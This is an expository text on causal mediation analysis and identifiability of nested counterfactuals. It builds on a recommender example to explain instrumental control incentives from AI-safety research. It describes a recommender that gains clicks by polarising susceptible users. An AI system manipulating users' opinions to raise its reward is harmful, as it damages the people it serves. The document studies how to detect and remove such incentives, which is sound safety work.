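Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are the pure direct and pure indirect effects. But *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) and *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) both use "natural indirect effect" for what Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. With that definition, the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect, here 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, avoids the ambiguity by reporting the interaction separately, which splits the 1.6 into 1.2 and 0.4.

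We used the total indirect effect when we said earlier that 1.6 of π1's clicks came from changing opinions. This is the right measure for a recommender that already runs π1, because it is the number of clicks the recommender would lose if its posts had left opinions as they would have been under π0. For a recommender that posts only neutral content, the relevant figure is 1.2, the number of clicks it would gain if users became polarised as they would under π1.

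*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends Pearl's identity to several agents acting over time. In one of its simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The effect through the later actions of the clinician and the AI is about 0.374, and the reverse effect through the patient's state is about −0.446. Subtracting the second from the first gives the total effect, 0.82. Here too, adding the two forward effects can give the wrong total.

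### The objection from reversed changes

Kawakami and Tian think the asymmetry between a change and its reverse is a serious defect. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, consider a model where smoking (X) raises blood pressure (M) and both affect heart disease (Y):

M = αX + ε^M

Y = βX + γM + δXM + ε^Y.

With δ = 0, the direct effect of changing X from x′ to x″ is β(x″ − x′), the indirect effect is αγ(x″ − x′), and reversing the change only reverses their signs. With the product term, the direct effect becomes (β + αδx′)(x″ − x′), which depends on the starting point. The paper's formulas imply that the total effect exceeds the sum of the two natural effects by αδ(x″ − x′)².

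They then set α = δ = 1 and β = γ = 0, so that M = X and Y = XM apart from noise. The natural direct effect of raising X from 0 to 1 is zero, so Pearl's identity seems to attribute the whole effect to blood pressure. For lowering X from 1 to 0, the identity subtracts the natural indirect effect of raising it, which is also zero, so the whole effect seems to come from the direct path. A researcher would have to say that smoking more harms the heart only through blood pressure, while smoking less helps it only in other ways.

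The formulas are right, and the contradiction goes away once we list the interaction separately. The same thing happened with the drug and the proteins. For the increase, both natural effects are zero and the interaction is 1, so no share of it belonged to blood pressure alone. Kawakami and Tian say that such paradoxes don't invalidate natural effects. But reporting a single percentage as "the proportion mediated" is a problem, because the percentage depends on which indirect effect is used. For the recommender, it is 46% with the pure indirect effect and 62% with the total one.

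An alternative for treatments that vary continuously is to divide the change into tiny steps and add up the direct and indirect effects of each step. The interaction in each step shrinks with the square of the step size, so the total interaction vanishes in the limit. In the smoking example with Y = XM, the direct and indirect effects are each one half, and both change sign when the change is reversed. A post that is either neutral or polarising has no intermediate levels, but averaging the pure and total effects does something similar and gives a direct effect of 1.2 and an indirect effect of 1.4. These figures are easier to report, but they rely on a convention that splits the interaction equally, and it's hard to see anything in the recommender itself that makes half of the extra click due to the post.

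### Natural and controlled effects

A controlled direct effect compares the same two policies with the intermediate variable set to one constant for everybody:

𝔼_π1[U_{O=o}] − 𝔼_π0[U_{O=o}].

Each value of o has one such effect. If everyone's opinion is moderate, switching from π0 to π1 raises expected clicks from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1. If everyone's opinion is polarised, the switch raises expected clicks from 1.2 to 3.2, so the effect is 2. Neither calculation needs an inner run.

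The natural direct effect of the same switch is 1, which equals the controlled effect at o = 0 only because π0 leaves every user moderate. In the total direct effect, each user has the opinion that π1 would produce. The polarising post adds 2 clicks for the 40% who would be polarised and 1 click for the other 60%. The average is 1.4, which no controlled effect can match by fixing o at the same value for every user.

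The natural and controlled direct effects of a treatment can differ for the same person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of treatment is zero because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment. The controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at a positive dose.

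Robins and colleagues describe a hypothetical river blindness trial in which researchers randomly assign patients to the drug ivermectin or a placebo, and a clinic treats a side effect that can damage their eyes. Outside the trial there is no clinic, and patients decide whether to buy the drug. The controlled direct effects of the clinic are its benefit if everybody takes ivermectin and its benefit if nobody does. The pure direct effect is its benefit if patients take the drug exactly when they would have outside the trial. An experiment could reproduce this situation only if patients decided about the drug before hearing about the clinic, since knowing about the clinic might change their minds.

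There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding O constant at any value blocks the path from the post through the opinion but not the direct arrow from the post to the clicks. Keeping the posts from π1 and changing everybody's opinion from moderate to polarised raises expected clicks from 1 to 3.2, but this increase of 2.2 measures the effect of opinions, not the effect of posts through opinions. It includes 0.6 clicks from changing the opinions of users who aren't susceptible, whom no post would have polarised.

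### Events from different worlds

Unnesting rewrites U_{O_π1} as a sum of terms that each hold O constant. Robins and colleagues call a quantity like U_{O_π1} "cross-world" because it requires two different values of the same decision for one person at one time. The sum is still cross-world, because each term joins the number of clicks under π0 with the opinion under π1. For example, one term joins "this user would click three times on a neutral post if polarised" with "this user would become polarised under π1".

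Suppose that nobody has recorded which users are susceptible, and that experimenters can set opinions directly. In one group of users, they impose a polarised opinion and show neutral posts, and 40% of users click three times. In another group, they show polarising posts, and 40% become polarised. If the users who would click three times are the same ones who would become polarised, the joint probability is 0.4 and the nested counterfactual is 1.2. If no user would do both, both quantities are 0. The two experiments are also consistent with any values in between, however many users take part. In the running example, we know that the answer is 1.2 only because T determines both responses in the model.

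The earlier models A and B differed in the probability that a user would be moderate after one post and hold a strong opinion after the other. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) has a medical version of this quantity, the probability that a person would get diabetes at one level of physical activity but not at another. In its list of possible sources of information, the paper classes this probability as an assumption, because no trial can measure it. A researcher who is confident that the change in activity never causes diabetes can set the probability to zero, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the trial.

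## When data and experiments determine a nested counterfactual

Someone who knows a model's functions can compute any nested counterfactual in it, but a causal graph and some data determine the value only if every model that fits both gives the same answer. Bareinboim and colleagues make this distinction in their account of learning agents, where the environment is a fully specified structural causal model and the agent has only a causal diagram of it.

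### Computing with known functions

If a recommender learns in a simulator, its designers have the functions and don't have to write them out, as long as they can rerun the simulator with the same random inputs. They can then do the inner and outer runs directly. If the query has a condition, they draw many settings of the random inputs and discard the ones that don't meet it, as Xia and colleagues do with their neural networks.

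Reusing the random seed can fail if the simulator draws all its random numbers from one stream. If it uses more of them after a polarising post than after a neutral one, the two runs from then on use different numbers for the same variables, so they no longer simulate the same user. Giving each variable its own stream fixes this.

A simulator fitted to logs always produces an answer, but we need a separate argument to show that the data determine that answer. Models A and B, the two models of posts and opinions introduced at the start, fit the same data perfectly but disagree about individual users.

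### What "identifiable" means

Correa and colleagues call a query identifiable from a graph and a collection of distributions if those distributions determine its value in every causal model with that graph. The distributions can come from passive observation, experiments, or both. You can prove that a query is not identifiable by finding two models with the same graph and distributions but different values for the query.

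In their graphs, a dashed two-headed arrow means that two variables may share a random input. Logs can then be badly misleading. In an example from Park and Lee, a patient's age affects both the choice between two treatments and the chance of recovery. With one choice of numbers, the recovery rates in the logs are 0% for treatment 0 and 25% for treatment 1. If the clinic assigned treatments at random, the rates would be 40% and 20%. Treatment 0 looks useless only because physicians give it to the oldest patients, who don't recover on either treatment.

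### From a nested counterfactual to ordinary probabilities

Correa and colleagues give a procedure that turns a nested counterfactual into quantities we can look for in data. For example, we may want the probability that the number of clicks would equal u if users read neutral posts but held the opinions that polarising posts would have given them. In the longer notation, this probability is P(U_{D=0,O_{D=1}} = u).

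1. **Unnest.** The unnesting theorem gives

   Σ_o Pr(U_{D=0,O=o} = u, O_{D=1} = o).

2. **Add the ancestors.** List every variable that can still affect one of these potential responses after the interventions. Only the user's susceptibility T can, so we include it and sum over its values:

   Σ_o Σ_t Pr(U_{D=0,O=o} = u, O_{D=1} = o, T = t).

3. **Write each variable with its parents as subscripts.** T already equals t, so by composition we can also set it to t without changing anything:

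   Σ_o Σ_t Pr(U_{T=t,D=0,O=o} = u, O_{T=t,D=1} = o, T = t).

   In larger graphs, causal irrelevance lets us drop any subscript that isn't a parent.

4. **Factorise.** With its parents fixed, a variable depends only on its random input. The inputs are independent in the recommender, so the joint probability is a product:

   Pr(U_{T=t,D=0,O=o} = u) × Pr(O_{T=t,D=1} = o) × Pr(T = t).

   Variables that share an input, directly or through a chain of shared inputs, have to stay together in one factor.

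5. **Check each factor for conflicting values.** A factor has a conflict if two of its subscripts set the same variable to different values. It also has one if a subscript sets a variable to one value while the factor lists a different value as that variable's outcome.

D is 0 in one factor above and 1 in another, but no single factor contains both values, so there is no conflict. A factor without a conflict describes a possible experiment, in which we set everything outside the factor to the values in the subscripts and observe the variables inside it. Correa and colleagues prove that a factor with a conflict, which describes no possible experiment, is not identifiable.

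If nobody records T, it becomes a hidden input that O and U share, and step 4 leaves the single factor Pr(U_{D=0,O=o} = u, O_{D=1} = o), whose subscripts set D to both 0 and 1. This is why, in the earlier example with unrecorded susceptibility, experiments on two groups of users were consistent with any value from 0 to 1.2.

Suppose we ask how many clicks, U, a polarising post (D = 1) would have got from the users who in fact read a neutral one (D = 0). The joint probability is Pr(U_{D=1} = u, D = 0). If the post and the clicks share a hidden input, both variables belong to one factor, and that factor contains a conflict because D is 1 in the subscript and 0 as an outcome.

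### The CTFID algorithm

Correa and colleagues turn the procedure into an algorithm called CTFID, which takes a graph, an unnested query, and a list of the available distributions. It first drops subscripts that can't matter and returns zero if the query describes an impossible event. It then adds the ancestors and splits the result into factors. For each factor without a conflict, it searches the list for a distribution from an experiment that did not intervene on the factor's variables, and uses an older algorithm to try to extract the factor from it. If it finds every factor, it multiplies them and sums over the extra variables; otherwise it reports failure.

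The algorithm is complete, meaning that it returns an expression whenever the query is identifiable. If it fails, no formula can compute the query from the graph and the listed distributions, because at least two models fit both but give different values for the query. Another experiment may supply a missing factor, but no experiment can remove a conflict. An extra assumption about the functions can sometimes make the query identifiable despite a conflict.

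Conditional queries need more care because the probability of an event given a condition is a ratio, and a conflicting factor that appears in both the numerator and the denominator cancels out. A second version of the algorithm handles these queries and is also complete.

Earlier algorithms, such as the one in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), assume that the analyst has the results of every possible experiment, but analysts rarely have these for a recommender's users. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) presents software that does the algebra.

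### The mediation formula and the missing users

With independent random inputs, each factor in the recommender example equals a conditional probability. Multiplying by u and summing gives Pearl's mediation formula:

𝔼_π0[U_{O_π1}] = Σ_t Pr(T = t) Σ_o Pr(O = o | D = 1, T = t) × 𝔼[U | D = 0, O = o, T = t].

The right-hand side contains no counterfactuals, so in principle an analyst could estimate all of it from the logs of a recommender that shows both posts to both kinds of user.

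In this recommender, though, the formula can't be computed from the logs. Users who aren't susceptible stay moderate after a polarising post, and moderate users in this group make 0 clicks on a neutral post, so they contribute 0.6 × 0 = 0. Susceptible users always become polarised after a polarising post, so the formula needs the average clicks among susceptible users who read a neutral post and hold a polarised opinion. The logs contain no such users, because nobody becomes polarised after a neutral post.

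If q is the missing average, the answer is 0.4q. If we know only that a user clicks between 0 and 5 times, the answer could be anything from 0 to 2.

The opposite comparison has the same problem. To find 𝔼_π1[U_{O_π0}], we need the average clicks, q′, among susceptible users who read a polarising post and stay moderate. The expectation is 0.6 + 0.4q′, which lies between 0.6 and 2.6. Since π1 gets 2.6 clicks per user, anywhere from 0 to 2 of them could have come from changing opinions. The original function for clicks has q′ = 1, so 1.6 clicks per user came from changing opinions. The rival function U′, which has no arrow from opinions to clicks, has q′ = 5, so none did.

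An experiment on opinions would determine both q and q′. To find q, researchers would have to polarise susceptible users by some means other than the post, perhaps a conversation, then show them a neutral post and count the clicks. If the running example's functions are right, the average will be 3 and the nested counterfactual will be 1.2. To find q′, they would show a polarising post while doing something to keep the reader moderate. In both cases, the intervention must affect clicks only through the reader's opinion. An ethics board might also object to polarising people on purpose.

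The theorems don't contradict this. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2025) assumes that every distribution is positive, so every combination of values occurs at least sometimes, and Xia and colleagues require the same of their data. The recommender breaks this assumption because O = T·D has no noise. Adding a little noise would make the query identifiable, but the estimate of q would depend on the few users who became polarised after a neutral post. Identifiability is a property of the graph given unlimited data, so it's worth checking how often each combination of values appears in the actual data before relying on it.

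### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

More experiments were enough to rescue the last example. In the next one they never are.

Suppose the post D affects the user's mood W, the mood affects the opinion O, and the user clicks if the opinion suits the mood. The graph is D → W → O → U, with an additional arrow W → U. All the variables are 0 or 1. E is a fair coin, the random input for W. The functions for the opinion and the clicks are

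O = W

U = 1 if O = W, and 0 otherwise.

There are two candidate functions for the mood:

- **Steady model:** W = E, whatever the post.
- **Flipping model:** W = E if D = 0, and W = 1 − E if D = 1.

For either post, the mood is 1 half the time in both models. Every other function is the same in both, so they should agree about any experiment that gives each user one post. We can verify this case by case:

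- If nobody intervenes, or if somebody sets only D, then W is a fair coin, O = W and U = 1 in both models.
- If somebody sets W, its function no longer matters, and the models are identical.
- If somebody sets O to o, then W is still a fair coin for either post. U is 1 when the coin matches o, which happens half the time in both models.
- Setting U changes nothing else, and setting several variables at once adds nothing new. Either W is among them, or it remains a fair coin.

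Computing 𝔼[U_{O_{D=1}}] for the policy that always chooses D = 0 takes two runs. The inner run uses D = 1 and records the opinion. The outer run uses D = 0 and holds the opinion at the recorded value. When D = 0, W = E in both models.

| Coin E | W in the outer run | O recorded in the steady model | U | O recorded in the flipping model | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

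With the intervention on O, the expected utility is 1 in the steady model and 0 in the flipping model. Without it, the expected utility is 1 in both. The change in opinion therefore lowers expected utility only in the flipping model, a difference that will matter for testing incentives.

CTFID detects the problem without constructing the models. After it unnests the counterfactual and adds ancestors, the mood appears as both W_{D=0}, which affects the clicks directly, and W_{D=1}, which determines the opinion. Both depend on the same coin, so they belong to one factor, Pr(W_{D=0} = w, W_{D=1} = w′), whose subscripts set D to different values.

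When a query isn't identifiable, the data may still limit its possible values. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) gives a general method for finding bounds on those values and reports that the bounds are often informative. They aren't in this case, because the data allow any answer from 0 to 1. If a share p of users follow the steady model and the rest follow the flipping model, the answer is p, but every experiment gives the same results whatever p is.

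An assumption about individuals can determine the answer. Suppose that switching from D = 0 to D = 1 never changes anyone's mood from 1 to 0. Half of users have W = 1 after either post, so the switch can't change anyone's mood from 0 to 1 either, because that would raise the share. Everyone therefore has the same mood after both posts, and the answer is 1. The assumption may be reasonable for a post, but the experiments don't support it over the alternatives.

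### Recanting witnesses

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, named the structure that causes this trouble. They study the effect of a change along some paths in a graph while the other paths carry the values they would have had without it. A recanting witness is a variable, other than the decision, that the change reaches and that affects the outcome both along a path that carries the change and along one that doesn't. The name refers to a witness who changes his story. In the example, W has its value from D = 1 where it affects the opinion and its value from D = 0 where it directly affects the clicks.

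If there is a recanting witness, the effect is not identifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment. If there isn't one and the random inputs are independent, those results are enough. For U_{X_π′}, a recanting witness is a variable that is downstream of the decision and affects U both through X and by a path that avoids X. The recommender has no such variable. T affects the clicks both through the opinion and directly, but it isn't downstream of the post, so it has the same value in both runs.

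One might object that the steady model is a cheat, since its arrow from D to W does nothing. Avin and colleagues avoid this with a three-sided die in place of the coin. Let R_0 and R_1 be the values of the witness R when the decision is 0 and when it is 1:

| Roll | R_0 and R_1 in their first model | R_0 and R_1 in their second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

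In both models, the decision affects R, which is 1 with probability 2/3 when the decision is 0 and 1/3 when it is 1. Avin and colleagues then add an outcome that is 1 if R is 1 along either of two paths or if a fair coin lands heads. Suppose one path carries R_0, the value R would take if the decision were 0, and the other carries R_1, the value it would take if the decision were 1. In the first model, at least one of them is always 1, so the outcome is always 1. In the second, both are 0 a third of the time, so the outcome is 1 with probability 5/6.

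Their motivating example is the AIDS drug AZT, which in their graph can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so no set of experiments can determine this effect.

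The answer to the same question about painkillers is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers and so never have to take two values at once. The two questions sound equally hard, and without drawing the graph, most people would not guess which one can be answered.

The result applies when the model's functions are unrestricted. Avin and colleagues point out that some special cases, such as linear models, remain identifiable even with a recanting witness. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the path's coefficients, so we don't need to know how one person's two values of the witness are related.

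### The dispute over assumptions that join worlds

Even without a recanting witness, the mediation formula assumes that U_{D=0,O=o} and O_{D=1} are independent given T. No ordinary experiment can check this cross-world assumption.

For an example of how that could go wrong, suppose all users are of one kind and each has two private fair coins. After a polarising post, the user's opinion equals the first coin, and after a neutral post it equals the second. A user who reads a neutral post clicks if their opinion matches the first coin, and a user who reads a polarising post clicks if their opinion matches the second.

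Whichever post we show, and whether or not we also set the opinion, half of users click, and clicks are statistically independent of opinions. The mediation formula therefore gives ½ for the probability that a user would click on a neutral post while holding the opinion a polarising post would have produced. The true value is 1, because that opinion equals the first coin, and neutral-post readers click when their opinion equals the first coin. If they instead clicked when their opinion differed from the first coin, the data would be the same, but the true value would be 0.

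In this model, O and U share random inputs. A correct graph would therefore have a two-headed arrow between them, and CTFID would report failure. But no experiment on posts and opinions gives anyone a reason to draw that arrow.

Dawid avoids such quantities. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes the decision-theoretic approach as staying entirely within the observable world. As with the aspirin, this approach is enough for choosing between policies, but not for working out how many of π1's clicks came from changing opinions.

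James Robins and Thomas Richardson keep potential responses but assume less about them. Each of their single-world intervention graphs contains the potential responses to one intervention, and we can read independencies off the graph by d-separation. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) shows that this is enough to rebuild the standard theory of what we can learn about interventions from experiments and observations. The graphs do not justify the mediation formula, which requires an independence between responses in different worlds.

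Robins and Richardson, with Ilya Shpitser, also offer a way to keep the question if the action has parts that someone could change separately. One can then ask about an action that mixes those parts. Suppose a post's headline affects clicks directly, while its text affects only the reader's opinion. Then U_{D=0,O_{D=1}} is the number of clicks on a post with a neutral headline and polarising text, which anybody can write and show to users. In the example with the two coins, every user would click on it, so the researchers would learn that the mediation formula's ½ was wrong.

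Splitting the post requires different assumptions, namely that the text affects clicks only through opinions and that the headline doesn't affect opinions at all. Many actions can't be split this way, and even when one can, the experiment measures the effects of a new post rather than dividing up the effects of the old one. Splitting the post wouldn't help with the steady and flipping models, because in them the post affects everything through the user's mood, and each user has only one mood at a time.

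The independence assumption seems easiest to defend when the designers wrote the environment, because they can check the code for shared inputs. With human users, I would trust the mixed post more, because its results can show that the analyst is wrong. The two-coin example is somewhat contrived, because a trait has to affect opinions after one post and clicks after the other, but never both after the same post. Ordinary hidden traits would usually also show up in a single-world experiment. The mediation formula is therefore a sensible estimate when splitting is impossible, but analysts who use it should state its assumptions.

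Some assumptions that join worlds can be tested. One example involves the casino that predicts each customer's choice of slot machine. Xia and colleagues point out that a graph with no shared input and a single arrow, from the machine to winning, implies that a customer's choice carries no information about how the other machines would have paid. The casino violates this, even though the results of ordinary experiments there would match all of the graph's predictions. But an experimenter could ask customers which machine they are about to play and then assign one at random. If the people who meant to play machine 2 won more often on machine 0 than customers in general did, the graph would be wrong.

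Bareinboim and colleagues use the term "counterfactual randomisation" for experiments that take account of an agent's intended action. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) define two classes of graphs whose assumptions such experiments can test. They note that a graph with stronger assumptions supports more conclusions but is harder to refute.

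### A calculus for counterfactuals

CTFID turns a query into a formula without showing why each step is valid. Correa and Bareinboim give three rules for deriving such formulas by hand: consistency, exclusion and independence. Consistency is composition stated in terms of probabilities, and exclusion is causal irrelevance. Independence allows adding or removing an observation, even one from another world, if d-separation implies that it carries no information about the outcome given everything else observed.

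The rules are complete when combined with the ordinary laws of probability. This means that a counterfactual is identifiable from the available distributions exactly when some sequence of these rules and laws reduces it to an expression in those distributions.

Deriving the mediation formula this way shows where the missing users come in. After unnesting and conditioning on T = t, we have to evaluate Pr(U_{D=0,O=o} = u | O_{D=1} = o, T = t). Then:

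1. By independence, remove O_{D=1} = o. This is the step to which Robins and Richardson object.
2. By independence again, add the observations D = 0 and O_{D=0} = o.
3. By consistency, D = 0 makes O_{D=0} the same as O, and together D = 0 and O = o make U_{D=0,O=o} the same as U. This leaves Pr(U = u | D = 0, O = o, T = t).

For susceptible users and o = 1, step 2 adds an observation with probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. An experiment that sets the opinion makes step 2 unnecessary.

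The independence rule requires a graph with variables from several worlds. One obvious choice is a twin network, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994, where two copies of the causal graph share their random inputs. Avin and colleagues extended this to any number of worlds. These graphs can give wrong answers because they may draw the same variable as several separate copies. In the recommender, T would have a copy in the actual world, in the world with D = 1, and in the world with D = 0 and O = o. The three copies are always equal, so observing one fixes the others. But in the graph, observing the actual copy doesn't block the path between the other two, which runs through their shared random input, so O_{D=1} and U_{D=0,O=o} wrongly look dependent given T.

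Correa and Bareinboim merge such copies and include only the ancestors of the variables in the question. Applying d-separation to their graph finds every independence that the causal diagram implies. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the diagram and the number of different interventions, whereas an earlier method could require exponentially many graphs.

### Searching for two models with neural networks

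To check identifiability, Xia and colleagues train two neural models that are consistent with the causal graph. Both are trained to fit the data, but one also minimizes the value of the query while the other maximizes it. The query is identifiable if and only if the two values match, in which case that value is the answer. In the example with moods, a perfect search would find the flipping model, with a value of 0, and the steady model, with a value of 1.

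A query is identifiable among neural network models exactly when it is identifiable among all structural causal models with the same graph. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Real training never makes the two values exactly equal, so one needs a statistical test to judge whether the gap is small enough to ignore.

The tests covered 32 problems, made from four queries, four graphs and two collections of data. They compared a sampling version of the models, which learned to produce samples that a second network could not distinguish from the data, with a likelihood version, which learned by maximising the likelihood of the data. The sampling version was more accurate on average. The likelihood version did slightly better on identifiable queries but much worse on the others, where it tended to give an answer that the data did not determine. That is the more dangerous mistake,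 because the user has no warning that the number is arbitrary. Given enough samples, the sampling version estimated the identifiable queries with an average error below 0.05, even when one of the observed variables had 16 dimensions.

All these methods start from a causal graph, and observational data usually fit more than one. Park and Lee study an agent that doesn't know which graph is correct and has to learn by trial and error which interventions yield the highest reward. Their algorithm finds the sets of variables on which it might be best to intervene in at least one of the possible graphs, so the agent can ignore the rest. They also use data from other environments to put bounds on the rewards, which can rule out more actions before the agent tries them. The agent can therefore choose well without settling on one graph. An analyst who wants to compute a nested counterfactual can run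 CTFID on each possible graph, but unless the resulting formulas agree, the choice of graph is another assumption to report with the answer.

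## Using nested counterfactuals to test for an incentive

Under π1, 1.6 of the recommender's 2.6 clicks per user came from changing opinions. That figure applies only to π1, but a designer choosing what to reward would want to know whether every recommender that does well on the reward would depend on changing opinions. Everitt and colleagues use the nested counterfactual U_{X_d} to define a test for this.

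### The definition

In a model with one decision, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X in decision context pa^D if, for all optimal policies π*,

𝔼_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ 𝔼_π*[U | pa^D].

If there are several utility nodes, U is their sum. The right side is the utility an optimal agent can expect in that context. The left side is the expected utility if the agent makes the same decision but X takes the value it would have had after decision d. If the two sides differ, the agent's utility depends on how its decision affects X.

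In the running example, every optimal policy posts polarising content to everyone, as π1 does, so there is only one case to check. Let X be the opinion O and let d = 0, the neutral post:

| Decision context | 𝔼_π1[U] | 𝔼_π1[U_{O_d}] with d = 0 | Incentive on O? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (susceptible) | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| T = 0 (not susceptible) | 1 | 1 | No |

If d = 1, both columns would be equal, because π1 chooses the polarising post anyway. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions of susceptible users, but not on those of other users, whom no post can polarise.

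The definition requires a difference, which can be in either direction. Suppose the clicks were U = 2D − O, so that polarised users click less. The best post for a susceptible user is still the polarising one, which gets 1 click against 0 for the neutral one. If the same user saw the polarising post but had the opinion a neutral post would have produced, they would click twice. Since 2 ≠ 1, there is an incentive on O, even though the system would get more clicks if its post didn't polarise the user. Accordingly, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes instrumental control incentives as a test of whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable, which is a different question from why the agent chose its policy. It is therefore worth checking the sign of the difference before concluding that the agent will push the variable in some direction.

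### A test that needs only the graph

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if at least one model with that graph has such an incentive in some context. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits one exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

For the first half of the proof, suppose there is no such path. Then either no directed path runs from D to X, or none runs from X to any utility node, since otherwise we could join the two paths. We showed earlier from causal irrelevance that U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε) in every setting in both cases, so the two expectations are equal in every context.

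For the second half, suppose the path exists, and write it as D = Z_0 → Z_1 → … → Z_n = U, with X somewhere along it. Let D be either 0 or 1, and build a model in which each variable after D on the path copies the one before it and every other variable is always 0. Then U = D, so the only optimal decision is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If we set d = 0, X is 0 in the inner run, and in the outer run the variables after X copy that 0 down to U. The utility is 0 instead of 1, so this model has the incentive.

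The second half produces one convenient model, which may not resemble the system we care about. The recommender's graph contains the path D → O → U, but if no users were susceptible, the same graph would describe a system with no incentive on opinions. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. He suggests that a proof might resemble the known result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models.

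So the criterion is most useful for ruling out incentives. Everitt and colleagues would remove the incentive on opinions by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still change opinions, but opinions would no longer affect the reward. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts, so a designer might train the model on users who each saw a single post.

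*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to agents that act over many steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on every later state and reward. An agent trained by the paper's method gets an approval reward at each step and doesn't optimise for rewards at later steps. It has control incentives only on the state its action leads to and the rewards for that step.

Carey and colleagues warn that ruling out an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. For instance, if the click predictor relied on the pages a user follows, the system could gain by getting users to follow partisan pages, and their opinions would probably change too.

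### Does one d have to work for every optimal policy?

The definition includes a decision d but doesn't specify whether the inequality must hold for every d, for a single d that works for all optimal policies, or for a d that can differ between policies.

The definition can't mean that the two sides differ for every d, because then no variable would ever have an incentive. Some optimal policy doesn't randomise, and if d is the decision that policy makes in the context, the two sides are equal by composition.

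The other two readings can disagree, as the flipping model shows. In that model, the post can flip the user's mood, but opinion and mood always match unless somebody intervenes, so every policy gets 1 click and every policy is optimal. The table gives 𝔼[U_{O_d}] for the two policies that ignore the coin in ε^D:

| Optimal policy | d = 0 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always D = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always D = 1 | 0 | 1 |

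For each policy, some d gives a value other than 1, so there is an incentive on O if d may vary with the policy. If the same d must work for both policies, there is no incentive, because d = 0 gives 1 for the first policy and d = 1 gives 1 for the second. In the steady model, where the post doesn't affect the mood, all four entries are 1, so there is no incentive whether or not d may vary.

The graphical criterion is true on both readings, so its proof can't be used to choose between them. The first half of the proof shows equality for every policy and every d, and the second half uses a model with only one optimal decision.

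The better reading is that d may depend on the policy, as it may in two other statements of the definition. The 2020 preprint by Carey and colleagues requires that for every optimal policy there exist a context and an alternative decision d for which the two sides differ. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* also puts "there exists some d" after "for all optimal policies". Carey's thesis, like the 2021 paper, doesn't quantify d. Letting d depend on the policy also fits the purpose of the test, because whichever optimal policy training produces in the flipping model, that policy's clicks depend on how its post affects the opinion.

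The preprint lets the context vary with the policy as well, while the 2021 definition fixes the context first. This doesn't affect whether a model has an incentive in some context. Suppose that in each context some optimal policy shows no difference for any d. A policy that copies the appropriate one in each context is also optimal and shows no difference in any context, so the incentive is absent under the preprint's definition too. We can't combine policies across values of d in the same way, because the two policies in the flipping model apply in the same context.

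No experiment can distinguish the steady model from the flipping model, so none can establish whether a system described by one of them has an incentive on opinions. Even in the flipping model, the incentive doesn't let us predict what the system will do, because the system gets the same number of clicks from either post.

### Value of control

Decision analysts had an older way to ask whether a variable is worth controlling. X has positive value of control if an agent could get more utility by choosing the function for X as well as its policy:

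max_π 𝔼_π[U] < max_{π,g} 𝔼_π[U_g],

where g replaces the function for X and takes the same inputs.

If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would post polarising content to everyone and make everyone polarised. Susceptible users would still click 5 times, and the others would click twice instead of once. Expected clicks would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, compared with 2.6 without this power.

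All of the extra 0.6 comes from users who aren't susceptible. They would click more if polarised, but no post can polarise them, so the system has no instrumental control incentive for these users. The incentive exists only for susceptible users. The post already polarises them, so the system would gain nothing from a more direct way of polarising them.

Value of control therefore includes things that an agent would like but can't bring about. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which could always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately. In the recommender example, susceptibility has positive value of control, since each user would click 5 times if all users were susceptible. But there can be no instrumental control incentive on susceptibility, because no directed path leads from the post to T.

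### Response incentives

A response incentive concerns the world's influence on the decision. A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) would change its decision in some setting ε, so that D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). X has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to it.

T has no response incentive in the running example because π1 makes the same decision for everyone. Suppose each polarising post carries a fee worth two clicks. It then brings in a net 3 clicks from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, so the only optimal policy is to post polarising content to susceptible users and neutral content to the rest, which gives T a response incentive. If the system chose every post as though T were 0, while the users stayed the same, its expected utility 𝔼[U_{D_{T=0}}] would fall from 1.2 to 0.

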